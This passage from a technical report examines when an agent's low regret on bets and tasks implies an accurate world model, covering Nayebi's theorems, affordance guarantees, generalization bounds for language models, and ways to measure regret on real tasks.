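An average over all transitions is not very informative in a large environment, where nearly every transition is rare or impossible. Nayebi also proves theorems that allow any weighting, including one based on the situations an agent meets and the predictions its tasks depend on. These theorems cover agents that see only part of their environment. They don't require the environment to be communicating, so they can apply to a growing transcript.

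### Betting on a single event

A history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A test pairs a fixed sequence of actions with an event that may follow from them. For an agent that answers customers' emails, the history is the correspondence so far, and a test might pair the action "offer a refund" with the event that the customer accepts. The test's probability p is the chance of the event, given the history and the actions. If we treat the history as the state, a test with one action and one possible observation is a transition.

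In each test, the agent bets on whether the event will occur. The prescribed actions then follow regardless of the bet, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly. A single run of the actions is enough to determine whether the bet was correct, so the agent doesn't have to return to an earlier history, which the diagnostic goals required.

Nayebi assumes that the agent's average regret is at most δ̄, with histories drawn from one distribution and tests from another. Call a test clear if p is at least γ away from one half, and let q be the share of clear tests among all pairs of a history and a test. By the betting lemma, a wrong bet on a clear test costs at least c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) in regret. Theorem 2 follows directly:

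average probability of a wrong bet on clear tests ≤ δ̄ / (q · c(γ)).

For γ = 0.25, c(γ) is 2/3. If half the tests are clear and the average regret is 0.01, the agent bets wrongly on at most 3% of the clear tests. If only 2% of the tests are clear, the bound rises to 75%, which is above the 50% error rate of random guessing.

Even with enough clear tests, the same bet could be right in all of them, so Nayebi also requires that at least a share η of tests have p ≥ ½ + γ and at least a share η have p ≤ ½ − γ. An agent that always bets against the event then has a regret of at least η · c(γ). With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.25 this is 0.067, so an agent with an average regret of 0.01 can't always be betting against the event.

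An agent could still meet this condition without using the history. For example, half the tests might be about whether the customer's reply will contain a vowel, and the other half about whether it will contain the word "zebra". An agent that always answers yes to the first kind and no to the second will almost never be wrong, whatever the customer has written so far.

Theorem 5 compares pairs of histories that end with the same observation. For example, two customers may both end with "What do you suggest?" after one asked for a refund and the other for a repair. An agent that remembers only the last message must make the same bet on whether each will accept a refund, so it does badly on at least one of them. If, in a share x of the cases tested, an agent's memory confuses the two histories and the correct bets are clearly opposite, its average regret is at least x · c(γ)/2, which is 0.1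 when γ = 0.25 and x = 0.3. Low regret on such pairs therefore requires a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

### From bets to probabilities

Theorem 2 shows only that the agent usually gets right which side of one half a probability lies on. Proposition 1 shows that plain bets can't reveal more than this, even if the agent bets perfectly. In Nayebi's example, the first observation is uninformative. After that, whatever the agent does, it sees zeros forever with probability r and ones forever otherwise. If r is above one half, the better bet on any event depends only on whether an endless run of zeros would satisfy it. A perfect agent therefore makes the same bets when r = 0.6 as when r = 0.9.

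The diagnostic goals reveal more because they repeat a transition N times and compare the number of successes with a threshold. If the agent can't repeat the transition, the threshold has to come from another source. Nayebi uses a lottery, letting the agent choose between winning if the event occurs and winning with a known probability λ. A perfect agent picks the event when its probability p is above λ and the lottery when p is below λ.

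With K thresholds, the lotteries have winning chances of (k − ½)/K for k = 1, …, K. The estimate p̂ is the share of thresholds at which the agent picks the event or, if the agent randomizes, its average probability of picking the event across the thresholds. With K = 10, the chances are 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. If p = 0.72, a perfect agent picks the event at the seven thresholds up to 0.65, so the estimate is 0.7.

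Theorem 3 bounds the squared error. If the agent's regret is at most δ̄ on average over histories, tests and thresholds, then

average (p̂ − p)² ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

To see why, suppose the estimate is too high by Δ. The agent produces this error with the smallest loss by picking the event at every threshold between p and p + Δ. Each wrong choice at threshold λ lowers its chance of success by λ − p, which averages Δ/2 over these thresholds. They make up a share Δ of all thresholds, so the average loss overall is about Δ²/2. Regret is this loss divided by the best achievable chance of success, which is at most 1, so regret is at least as large as the loss. The term 1/(4K²) accounts for the gaps between thresholds.

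In the example with p = 0.72, an agent that acts as if the probability were 0.9 also picks the event at 0.75 and 0.85. Its average regret is 0.019, so the theorem limits its error to 0.20. Its actual error is 0.18, so the bound is fairly tight here.

With K = 10 and an average regret of 0.005, the mean squared error is at most 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125, or a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.11. The bound does not depend on the number of states or possible histories, so it would be the same for an agent in the five-state row and an agent that answers emails. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 every time gives a typical error of 0.29, so the bound is informative. But a mean squared error of 0.0125 still allows errors of 0.5 in up to 5% of cases.

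More thresholds barely help in this example. With K = 100, the typical error is still 0.10, because nearly all of the bound comes from the regret.

Asking the agent for its probabilities would be simpler, but its answers can disagree with its choices. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave small language models decisions in which the better action depends on whether a probability is above or below a threshold between 0.091 and 0.909. The models often chose actions that were wrong according to their own stated probabilities, and those probabilities shifted when the payoffs changed. Fine-tuning made the models much more consistent. More capable models may need less fine-tuning. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single stated probability gives over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred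 from all of a model's responses, at least for the best models.

Theorem 3 doesn't depend on what an agent states. An agent that knows the right probability but bets against it has high regret, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Rare events

A typical error of 0.11 is too large to be useful for an event with a probability of 0.01. Someone who knows nothing about the environment could estimate that probability as zero and be off by only 0.01.

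With K = 10, the lowest threshold is 0.05, so an agent that treats the event as impossible makes the same choices as one that knows its probability is 0.01, and both have zero regret. With K = 100, the two agents differ only at the threshold of 0.005, where picking the lottery has a regret of 0.5, or 0.005 averaged over all 100 thresholds. An agent that treats every such event as impossible would therefore still meet the assumption in the example above. For the theorem to guarantee a smaller error than always estimating zero, the average regret would have to be below 0.00005, and K would have to be above 50.

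This matters for text because almost every exact reply is improbable. What the guarantee covers depends on the events chosen, and the theorem is much more useful for broader events, such as whether a customer accepts an offer or whether a program runs without an error.

The bets can be adapted to rare events, although Nayebi doesn't discuss this. If an event's probability p is known to be at most 0.02, the chance of winning each lottery can be divided by 50. Because regret is a ratio, it is the same as if p were multiplied by 50 and the lotteries were unchanged. The original proof then applies to 50p, and the typical error in p falls from 0.11 to 0.0022. The limit of 0.02 has to come from outside knowledge, and even an agent that bets perfectly would win fewer than one bet in 50.

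### Visited histories and tested actions

The histories and the actions in a test can come from different sources. An observer can take histories from the agent's normal work and ask what would happen if the agent then did something it would never normally do. Using the recovered model for planning requires such tests, because a planner has to compare the agent's usual action with the alternatives.

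Suppose the agent that always moves right in the five-state row bets perfectly on the results of moving right but treats "left" as if it never worked, when it actually works with probability 0.6. With ten thresholds, its regret on tests of "left" is 0.3. If these make up 1% of the tests, its average regret is 0.003, which meets the assumption in the example above. If they make up 10%, its average regret is 0.03, which doesn't. If no test includes "left", the agent has no regret, and Theorem 3 gives no information about what "left" does.

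As with rarely visited states, the regret within a category that makes up a share s of the tests can be as high as δ̄/s. The underlying limit, Nayebi notes, is that a theorem like this can't force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, study what untested actions cost a planner. Their world models generate a video of what each action would lead to, and a planner picks an action based on these videos. They bound the planner's shortfall using the model's typical error on the training data and the density ratios of the best policy and the planned one. Suppose there is only one situation, the planner picks the action with the highest estimated value, and the best action and the planned action make up shares u and v of the data. The bound then simplifies to

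shortfall ≤ (typical error) × √(1/u + 1/v).

Kim and colleagues first remove any error common to all actions, which can't affect the planner's choice, but the bound also holds without this step.

Suppose an action's value is the probability of a single success event, and take the typical error of 0.11 from Theorem 3. If the tests cover two actions equally, the factor is √(2 + 2) = 2 and the shortfall is at most 0.22. If the best action appears in 4% of the tests and the planned action in the rest, the factor is 5.1 and the bound is 0.57. At 1%, the bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out, and if the best action never appears, there is no bound.

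When the data contain a few examples of an action, giving those examples extra weight in training can help the model learn more about it. This doesn't help if the action never appears, so Kim and colleagues collect new data where coverage is missing. They also estimate which decisions the data support well enough to trust. In a simulated task in which a robot pushes objects around a table, the average shortfall was 0.06 for trusted decisions and 0.38 for the others. The visual quality of the generated videos did not indicate which decisions were good.

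A planner's choices also change which situations come next, so covering more actions in the old histories is not always enough. *PlayWorld* (2026) argues that video models used to evaluate or improve robot policies are limited by their accuracy in the situations those policies produce. Small errors in predicting contact with objects can grow quickly as the model predicts further ahead, until it ranks policies in the wrong order. *PlayWorld* addresses this by collecting data on many kinds of contact, to approximate what any policy might encounter.

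### Extending accuracy from a few histories to all of them

Theorem 3 holds only on average over histories, and each new prediction requires its own bets. Theorem 4 gives a model for every history, but it assumes the environment has a linear structure.

The assumption is that there are d core tests whose probabilities summarize everything relevant in a history. Write s(h) for the list of these probabilities after history h. For each action a and observation o, there must be a fixed d × d matrix B such that

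B s(h) = the probabilities that o follows a and that each core test then succeeds.

The matrices are the same for every history, so anyone who knows them and the current list can predict the results of any sequence of actions by repeated multiplication.

To find the matrices, the observer picks d histories whose lists are linearly independent and makes those lists the columns of a matrix S. For each action and observation, the probabilities on the right-hand side, measured at the same histories, form a matrix Y. Because Y = BS, the observer can calculate B = YS⁻¹. Threshold bets provide estimates of both S and Y, so accuracy at d histories extends to all others.

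The calculation also magnifies errors. Let κ be the largest factor by which S⁻¹ can stretch a vector, let |A| and |O| be the numbers of actions and observations, and let ε be the bound from Theorem 3, 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). Theorem 4 requires

d √((1 + |A||O|) ε) ≤ 1/(2κ).

The squared errors in all entries of all the matrices then sum to at most Cε, where

C = 8d² (1 + |A||O|) (κ² + κ⁴ Σ‖Y‖²),

and ‖Y‖ is the largest factor by which Y can stretch a vector.

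If an environment has five core tests, two actions and five observations, and each chosen history makes one core test certain and the other four impossible, then κ = 1. The condition then requires ε to be below about 0.0009, compared with 0.0125 in the earlier example of Theorem 3. With 100 thresholds, the average regret has to be below about 0.00044 instead of 0.005. Even at this limit, C is at least 2,200, so the bound on the sum of squared errors is at least 2. Across the 250 matrix entries, the theorem therefore allows a typical error of 0.09 per entry.

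Most histories would be less convenient. Suppose there are two core tests, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after one history and 0.1 and 0.9 after another. Then κ is 1.25. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.4 after one history and the reverse after the other, κ is 5 and κ⁴ is 625. Bets therefore have to be far more accurate when the histories lead to similar predictions.

For text, the main obstacle is the number of pairs of actions and observations. If each action and each observation is one of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰ pairs. Even with 50 core tests and κ = 1, ε has to be at most 10⁻¹⁴, which requires more than 5 million thresholds and an average regret below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Nayebi expects the theorem's assumptions to hold in restricted deployments with a finite workflow that someone can reset.

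There is some evidence that language models have a similar structure. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built large tables with a row for each history and columns for possible continuations, with entries based on the logarithms of a model's next-token probabilities. They found that, in a wide range of models, a table of much lower rank was a good approximation, so combining a few rows reproduced the others fairly well. They also generated a coherent continuation of a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated, nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) uses this structure to represent a language model through a set of "basis histories", much as Theorem 4 uses d histories.

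These results don't show that Theorem 4 applies to text. The theorem requires probabilities to be exactly linear, but Golowich and colleagues found an approximate linear structure in the logarithms of probabilities. They also studied language models' predictions rather than the replies of the people and programs an agent deals with.

### A guarantee for actions that reliably work

Another approach restricts the guarantee to actions the agent can carry out reliably. Khetarpal and colleagues consider abstract actions such as "pick up the red block", which may each involve many small movements. An abstract action is afforded in a state if its result is close to what the agent intends. For example, picking up a block is afforded when nothing is on top of it, but not when it is at the bottom of a stack.

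Their Theorem 1 combines a weighted assumption with a uniform conclusion. The assumption allows a deterministic agent's regret to exceed ζ on a share δ of its tasks, where regret is the best achievable chance of success minus the agent's own. The conclusion covers every afforded pair of a state and an abstract action. The environment must again be communicating, which excludes a growing transcript.

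The observer uses the same diagnostic goals as before and records the agent's choice at every threshold. An agent that sometimes fails may switch its bet more than once, so the observer looks for the single switching point that fits the choices best. A few isolated failures then hardly affect the estimate. With n tries and any ε > 0, the theorem states that

Pr( |P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε ) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ),

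where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

For n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, φ is 0.055 and ρ is 0.436. With ε = 0.05, the error exceeds about 0.105 with probability at most 0.03. In the theorem, n is the goal depth, but in the proof it is the number of tries, so this example needs a goal depth of 201. The proof also applies this bound to overestimates and underestimates separately, so the probability of an error this large in either direction is at most 0.06.

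The result depends heavily on assuming that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. With 1,000 tries, the bound on the probability falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, because it becomes extremely unlikely that enough independent failures occur next to one another. But a deterministic agent either fails a given task or doesn't, so the only randomness is in which tasks someone draws. The observer goes through all the thresholds for the same transition rather than drawing tasks at random, and a wrong belief about that transition causes failures at many neighboring thresholds.

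Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.5, but the agent acts as if it were 0.65. With 100 tries, its regret exceeds 0.1 at 14 consecutive thresholds out of 101. If a third of the transitions are like this and the agent is perfect on the rest, its regret exceeds 0.1 on only 4.6% of the diagnostic tasks. This is within the allowed 5%, yet the recovered probability is wrong by about 0.15 for a third of the transitions. According to the theorem, errors above 0.105 should have a probability of at most 3%.

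A weaker bound holds without independence. For the best-fitting switching point to move εn thresholds beyond the range that regret of up to ζ allows, the agent must fail on at least half of the thresholds in between. If it fails on a share δ of all diagnostic tasks, the share of transitions with that many failures is at most about 2δ/ε. With δ = ε = 0.05, this bound is 2, which is vacuous because a share can't exceed 1. To limit such errors to 3% of transitions at the same ε, δ must be below 0.00075, and more tries don't loosen this requirement.

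Khetarpal and colleagues also report an experiment in which a language model predicted the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. In one version, the planner considered every action, and in the other, a language model first suggested which actions were afforded. With three blocks, the second version needed an average of 2.75 search simulations to find a rewarding state, while the first found none in four. With five blocks, the second version scored 1.56 in the simulated environment, compared with 0.79 for the first. These averages come from only four random seeds. The experiment tests whether restricting the actions makes search more efficient, not whether Theorem 1 holds, because Khetarpal and colleagues did not recover transition probabilities from the agent's choices or measure how often its regret exceeded ζ.

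## Have weighted guarantees been proved for real language models?

Researchers have proved weighted guarantees for language models with up to 70 billion parameters, but only for how well they predict text. These generalization bounds put an upper limit on a model's average loss over the distribution its text came from, so each context counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If the text includes conversations, the model must predict some tokens from other people's replies, so a low loss is some evidence of an accurate world model.

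The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits (using base 2) or 2.08 nats (using natural logarithms). One nat is 1.44 bits. A model that guesses uniformly always has a loss of log V, where V is the vocabulary size. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, log V is 15.62 bits, so a higher bound would be vacuous.

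### Why a compressible model can't have overfitted much

A low training loss can be misleading because the model may have memorized the text. If the model is chosen before anyone sees the data, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss on m independent documents understates the true average by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²/Δ²), where Δ is the range of possible losses.

Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee must hold for every model that training could have produced. The proof divides a total failure probability δ among them, giving a share of 2^(−B) to a model that takes B bits to write down. These shares add up to at most 1 if no model's code is the beginning of another's. Setting exp(−2mt²/Δ²) equal to δ · 2^(−B) and solving for t gives

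true average loss ≤ training loss + Δ √( (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The number of possible texts doesn't appear in this formula, and the number of parameters matters only through B. With 10 million documents and a range of 19 bits, a model that compresses to a million bits has a penalty of about 3.5 bits. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so at 16 bits each, its penalty would be about 160 bits.

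The loss must have a finite range, but it grows without limit as the probability a model gives the actual next token approaches zero. Lotfi and colleagues solved this in 2023 with prediction smoothing, which replaces each predicted probability p with (1 − α)p + α/V, where V is the vocabulary size. The loss then never exceeds log(V/α), which is about 19 bits for GPT-2 with α = 0.1. All the loss bounds below apply to smoothed models.

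### Counting tokens instead of documents

Lotfi and colleagues needed extreme compression because they used documents as the data points. They trained GPT-2 models by adjusting only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random projection turned into low-rank changes to the initial weights. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models but made the models much worse. The compressed 124-million-parameter model had a loss of 10.5 bits on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary one, and often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

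There are far more tokens than documents, but tokens in the same document depend on one another. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) handles this dependence by taking each token's loss minus its expected value given the preceding text. This difference averages zero whatever came before, so the running total is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler whose bets are always fair but whose stakes may depend on earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits such a total in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent terms, so m can be the number of tokens, which is 9 billion for one of the paper's datasets and 1.2 trillion for the other.

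With this much data, reducing the precision of the finished model's parameters (quantization) is enough compression. The results below include Meta's LLaMA2 models at 2 bits per parameter:

| Model | Data points | Compression | Bound (bits per token) | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | Documents | Quantization only | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Documents | Restricted training | 12.12 | 15.62 |
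| GPT-2, 849 million | Documents | Restricted training | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Tokens | Quantization only | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Tokens | Quantization only | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Tokens | Quantization only | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Tokens | Quantization only | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The largest LLaMA2 model has the worst bound of the three, although it fits the data best. The penalty grows with the square root of the compressed size, so ten times as many parameters make it about 3.2 times as large.

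Counting tokens also changes what the bound covers, from performance on new documents to performance on new next tokens drawn after each context already in the dataset. In the 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the token bound doesn't cover new contexts, but argue that it is still informative because many different tokens could follow most contexts, so memorizing the one that did wouldn't be enough. When they estimated how well GPT-2 models of several sizes would do on these newly drawn tokens, the estimates had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks.

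### Reducing the penalty for size

Let C be the model's compressed size in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Azuma's inequality gives a penalty proportional to √C, which is much larger than C when C is small. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, proved a martingale inequality that takes into account how much the loss actually varies from token to token. Their penalty is

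C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (increase in loss from quantization),

where Σ measures the variation in the loss and √(2C) is the cost of smoothing.

The paper gives an example with 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. At 3 bits per parameter, C is about 0.1 and the penalty is about 1.8 nats. Adding a training loss of about 2 nats gives a bound of 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. The paper also evaluates the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 4 bits per parameter. The bound improved with model size, but the evaluation leaves out the largest model because it didn't quantize properly. At 4 bits, the first term and the smoothing term alone come to about 2 nats.

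Quantization uses bits for every parameter, however little the parameter stores. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) instead records how to repeat the model's training. The model, called the student, generates many candidate batches of training text from a known random seed. A teacher model trained on real text picks one of them, using a rule that makes the picked batch look like a random sample of the teacher's writing. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only which candidate the teacher picked. Recording the pick takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. Anyone with the seed and the list of picks can repeat the training and get exactly the same student.

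For models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter. This reduces the first term and the smoothing term in Finzi and colleagues' formula from about 2 nats to 0.64. Qiu and colleagues also trained models to predict single characters from an alphabet of 96, for which random guessing has a loss of 4.56 nats. With 2 billion characters of training data, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters.

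The guarantee applies to the smoothed student, not to the teacher. The bound needs only the code's length, which is much easier to calculate than the code itself. Producing the code would be impractically slow because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the disagreement between the two models.

### What a test on new text already provides

This kind of guarantee doesn't require compression if new text is available, because the model is fixed before anyone draws that text. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly.

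Some certificates are therefore hard to justify as guarantees. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Their penalty depends on how many sets of features the dictionary allows, not on the model's size. They tested the certificate on 70,000 new sequences of 32 tokens, with heavy smoothing (α = 0.5). The bound is 14.84 bits for the smallest GPT-2, where random guessing gives 15.62, and 13.60 bits for Google's Gemma-2B, where random guessing gives 17.97.

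About 7 bits of the GPT-2 bound come from counting sets of features. The chosen set leaves out only 177 of 24,576 features, so counting the possible sets of 177 omitted features instead would reduce this term to about 1.4 bits. But Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the frozen model gives an even tighter bound. On the same 70,000 sequences, it would add less than 0.1 bits to the measured loss. They value their bound because it relates the model's performance to its internal structure.

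Compression bounds are also most useful for explaining why training on a finite dataset works. A large test set gives a simpler and usually stronger guarantee about average loss. Both methods limit only the loss, and turning that into a limit on a world model's error requires further information.

### The entropy of text is unknown

Even a perfect model has some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. If two next tokens are equally likely, the lowest possible average loss is 1 bit. In general,

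average loss = entropy of the text + excess.

The entropy is the loss of a model that assigns the true probabilities, so only the excess measures a model's error. The excess is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution P and the model's distribution P̂, which is the expected value of ln(P/P̂) when P generates the tokens.

Pinsker's inequality converts this into total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2) with KL in nats. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, the bound is 4.28 bits. If the entropy were 3 bits per token, the excess would be at most 1.28 bits and the average total variation error at most 0.67. If the entropy were 1 bit, the excess could be 3.28 bits, and the inequality would give 1.07, which is vacuous because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

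Nobody knows which figure is closer. Each model's loss is an upper limit on the entropy of the text, but limiting how far the loss exceeds the entropy requires a lower limit on the entropy. Text that looks random to every existing model might still be predictable, like the encrypted replies in the earlier example. Researchers estimate the entropy by extrapolating how loss falls as models and datasets grow, but these estimates are forecasts from a fitted curve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, point out that the KL divergence from the data distribution can't generally be estimated. It can be estimated when the text was generated by another model with known probabilities, as in requential coding, but then it measures divergence from that model rather than from the distribution of real-world text.

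### People wrote the contexts and chose the actions

The loss on a transcript covers both sides of the conversation, but a world model only has to predict the replies. If replies make up a tenth of the tokens, an average excess loss of 0.01 nats per token allows an excess of up to 0.1 nats per token on the replies.

The contexts also come from human writing, whereas an agent in use sees contexts that it partly wrote itself. The change-of-measure inequality can transfer the guarantee to those contexts, but a text's density ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token of a 1,000-token text is 1% more probable under the agent than among human writers, the whole text is about 21,000 times more probable, and the bound on the average excess grows by at least that factor.

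One recent bound does use the model's own outputs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds how often a fine-tuned model succeeds at tasks that a program can check. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, has 4 billion parameters, but the bound only requires compressing the changes made in fine-tuning, because the original model was fixed beforehand. With about 450,000 math problems, the penalty of 7–8% corresponds to roughly a kilobyte of changes. The paper treats the model's random choices as noise drawn in advance, so each answer is a fixed function of the task and the noise.

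In math, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the measured accuracy, but above both random guessing and the original model's accuracy. In the database tasks, the model could query the database for up to five turns, so the guarantee covers contexts that the model helped create. However, the guarantee is about success, and a necessity theorem would be needed to conclude anything about a world model from it. It also holds only for tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

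Written text also doesn't record the results of actions its writers didn't take, so a low loss is no evidence that the model predicts those results correctly, as with the untested "left" in the five-state row.

Even data on actions people did take can mislead a model, because the text may not include their reasons. Suppose a company's staff mostly offered refunds to customers who had already asked for one by phone, and 90% accepted. If the company's emails don't mention the calls, a model that predicts 90% acceptance has the lowest possible loss on them. That prediction could still be badly wrong for an agent that offers refunds to everyone.

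### Small errors add up over a text

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. An excess of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by √5, or about 2.2, which is vacuous because that distance can't exceed 1. The bound already reaches 1 at 200 tokens. Guaranteeing a total variation distance of at most 0.1 over 1,000 tokens with this inequality would require an excess of at most 0.00002 nats per token.

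The bounds above are far from this. The bound for Qiu and colleagues' largest character model, trained on 20 characters per parameter, is 0.26 nats above the training loss. Even if the training loss equaled the entropy, the bound from Pinsker's inequality would be vacuous after eight characters.

Sometimes the bound is large because the total variation distance itself is large, not because the inequality is loose. Suppose each token is a fair coin flip, but the model gives heads a probability of 0.57. The excess is about 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats over 1,000 flips. The true process produces about 500 heads and the model about 570, and the total variation distance is about 0.97. But the same KL divergence can also come from rare, extreme errors. If the model is perfect on 99% of texts and has an excess of 1,000 nats on the rest, the average is still 10 nats per text, but the total variation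 distance is at most about 0.01.

Chen and colleagues use a measure that can, and prove that it depends much less on length. They count the share of real texts that the model underrates by a factor of N or more:

Cov(N) = Pr( P(text) / P̂(text) ≥ N ), for texts drawn from P.

A text adds at most its own probability to Cov(N), however badly the model underestimates it. For example, if a text has a probability of 0.001 and never occurs in 500 training examples, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but Cov(N) is only 0.001.

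The proof concerns the model that gives the training data the highest probability. Suppose a model gives 5% of real texts at most 1/1,000 of their true probability. On each such text in the training data, the model's log-probability is at least 6.9 nats lower than the true distribution's. With enough data, the model can't make up for this on other texts, so the true distribution fits the data better. If the true distribution is among the available models, the best-fitting model therefore can't have this flaw.

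For a family of simplified language models with fixed features, the resulting bound on Cov(N) grows only with the logarithm of text length. With a million training texts and N = 1,000, going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per text increases the bound by a factor of about 1.7. In the worst case, the KL divergence grows in proportion to length, so it would increase by a factor of 100. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence at the end of training was also proportional to length, but Cov(N) didn't depend on length.

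The theorem assumes that one of the available models matches the true distribution exactly, which nobody can check for human text, and that training finds the best-fitting model. Chen and colleagues show that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, can bring back the dependence on length, and that rescaling its updates removes that dependence.

Low Cov(N) also limits only how far the model's probabilities for real texts fall below the true ones, not how much probability it gives to unrealistic ones. If 99.8% of a model's outputs are nonsense and the rest follow the true distribution, it gives every real text 1/500 of its true probability, so Cov(1,000) is zero. Such a model can be good enough for a math problem, where it can make 1,000 attempts and a program can pick out a correct answer. A planner that uses the model to predict people's replies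 has no program to pick out the realistic ones, so nearly all the replies it simulates could be ones that nobody would give.

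## Can the assumptions of a weighted theorem be checked on real-world tasks?

Under Nayebi's weighted theorems, an agent's average regret on bets implies something about its world model. Nayebi suggests that the lottery version could work for frontier agents in open-ended, real-world settings. To apply it, someone would have to measure the agent's regret, decide which histories and tests to average over, and collect enough of them.

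### A limit on regret from the success rate

An observer can estimate an agent's chance of success V by counting successes, but for most real tasks nobody knows V\*, the best achievable chance. V\* can't exceed 1, however, so

regret = 1 − V/V\* ≤ 1 − V.

This holds for each task, so the average regret is at most one minus the average success rate.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents freelance projects that human professionals had already completed. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The average regret is therefore at most 0.975 for the first agent and 0.587 for the second.

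Even the second figure, 0.587, is too high to be useful. If the projects were bets, an agent that flips a coin each time would have a regret of at most 0.5, so the figure would not rule it out. The theorem with lotteries would limit the mean squared error to 2 × 0.587 = 1.17, but squared errors between probabilities never exceed 1 anyway.

A better estimate of V\* wouldn't help here. A professional has already produced files that meet the standard for each project, so a policy that output those files would succeed almost every time. V\* is therefore close to 1, and the agent's true regret is close to 0.587.

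For other tasks, the limit can be far too high. If the best possible negotiator gets a refund 40% of the time and the agent does too, the agent's regret is 0, but the limit calculated from its success rate is 0.6. Knowing the average of V\* over all tasks wouldn't solve this, because regret is a ratio calculated separately for each task. Suppose V\* is 1 on one task and 0.1 on another, and the agent always succeeds at the first and never at the second. Its average regret is 0.5, but calculating regret from its average success rate of 0.5 and the average V\* of 0.55 would give about 0.09.

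### Bets that even a perfect agent loses

The success rate is an especially poor guide to regret on the bets in Nayebi's theorems, because many of them are about uncertain events. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect agent wins 75% of plain bets. When it can choose between the event and a lottery, and the lottery's chances are also spread evenly, it wins two thirds. Its regret is zero, but the upper limit on regret calculated from its success rate is 1/3. With that limit, the theorem allows a mean squared error of 2/3, whereas guessing 0.5 every time gives an error of only 0.083.

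The observer can do better by ignoring regret and scoring the recovered probabilities directly. Nayebi doesn't discuss this, but it follows from a standard identity. Let p be an event's true probability, p̂ the estimate from the agent's choices, and y the outcome (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't). Then

average (p̂ − y)² = average (p̂ − p)² + average p(1 − p).

The left-hand side is the Brier score. Computing it requires only the agent's choices and the outcomes, and it is never smaller than the mean squared error of the estimates. For the perfect agent in the example, it limits that error to at most 0.167, a quarter of the limit from the success rate.

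The last term measures how unpredictable the events are. Like the entropy of text, it is unknown, but it cancels when one Brier score is subtracted from another for the same events. Always guessing 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the observer can conclude that the agent's mean squared error is 0.083 lower than the guesser's without knowing either error. For these bets, the theorem's conclusion is easier to test than its assumption.

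### Which tasks to average over

The average also depends on a distribution of tasks, which someone has to specify. Khetarpal and colleagues define a robot's reliable skills by how often they work across a distribution of tabletop tasks. Specifying the distribution is easy when researchers set the tasks themselves. For a deployed agent, the obvious choice is the distribution of tasks it is given in use, which software engineers call the operational profile.

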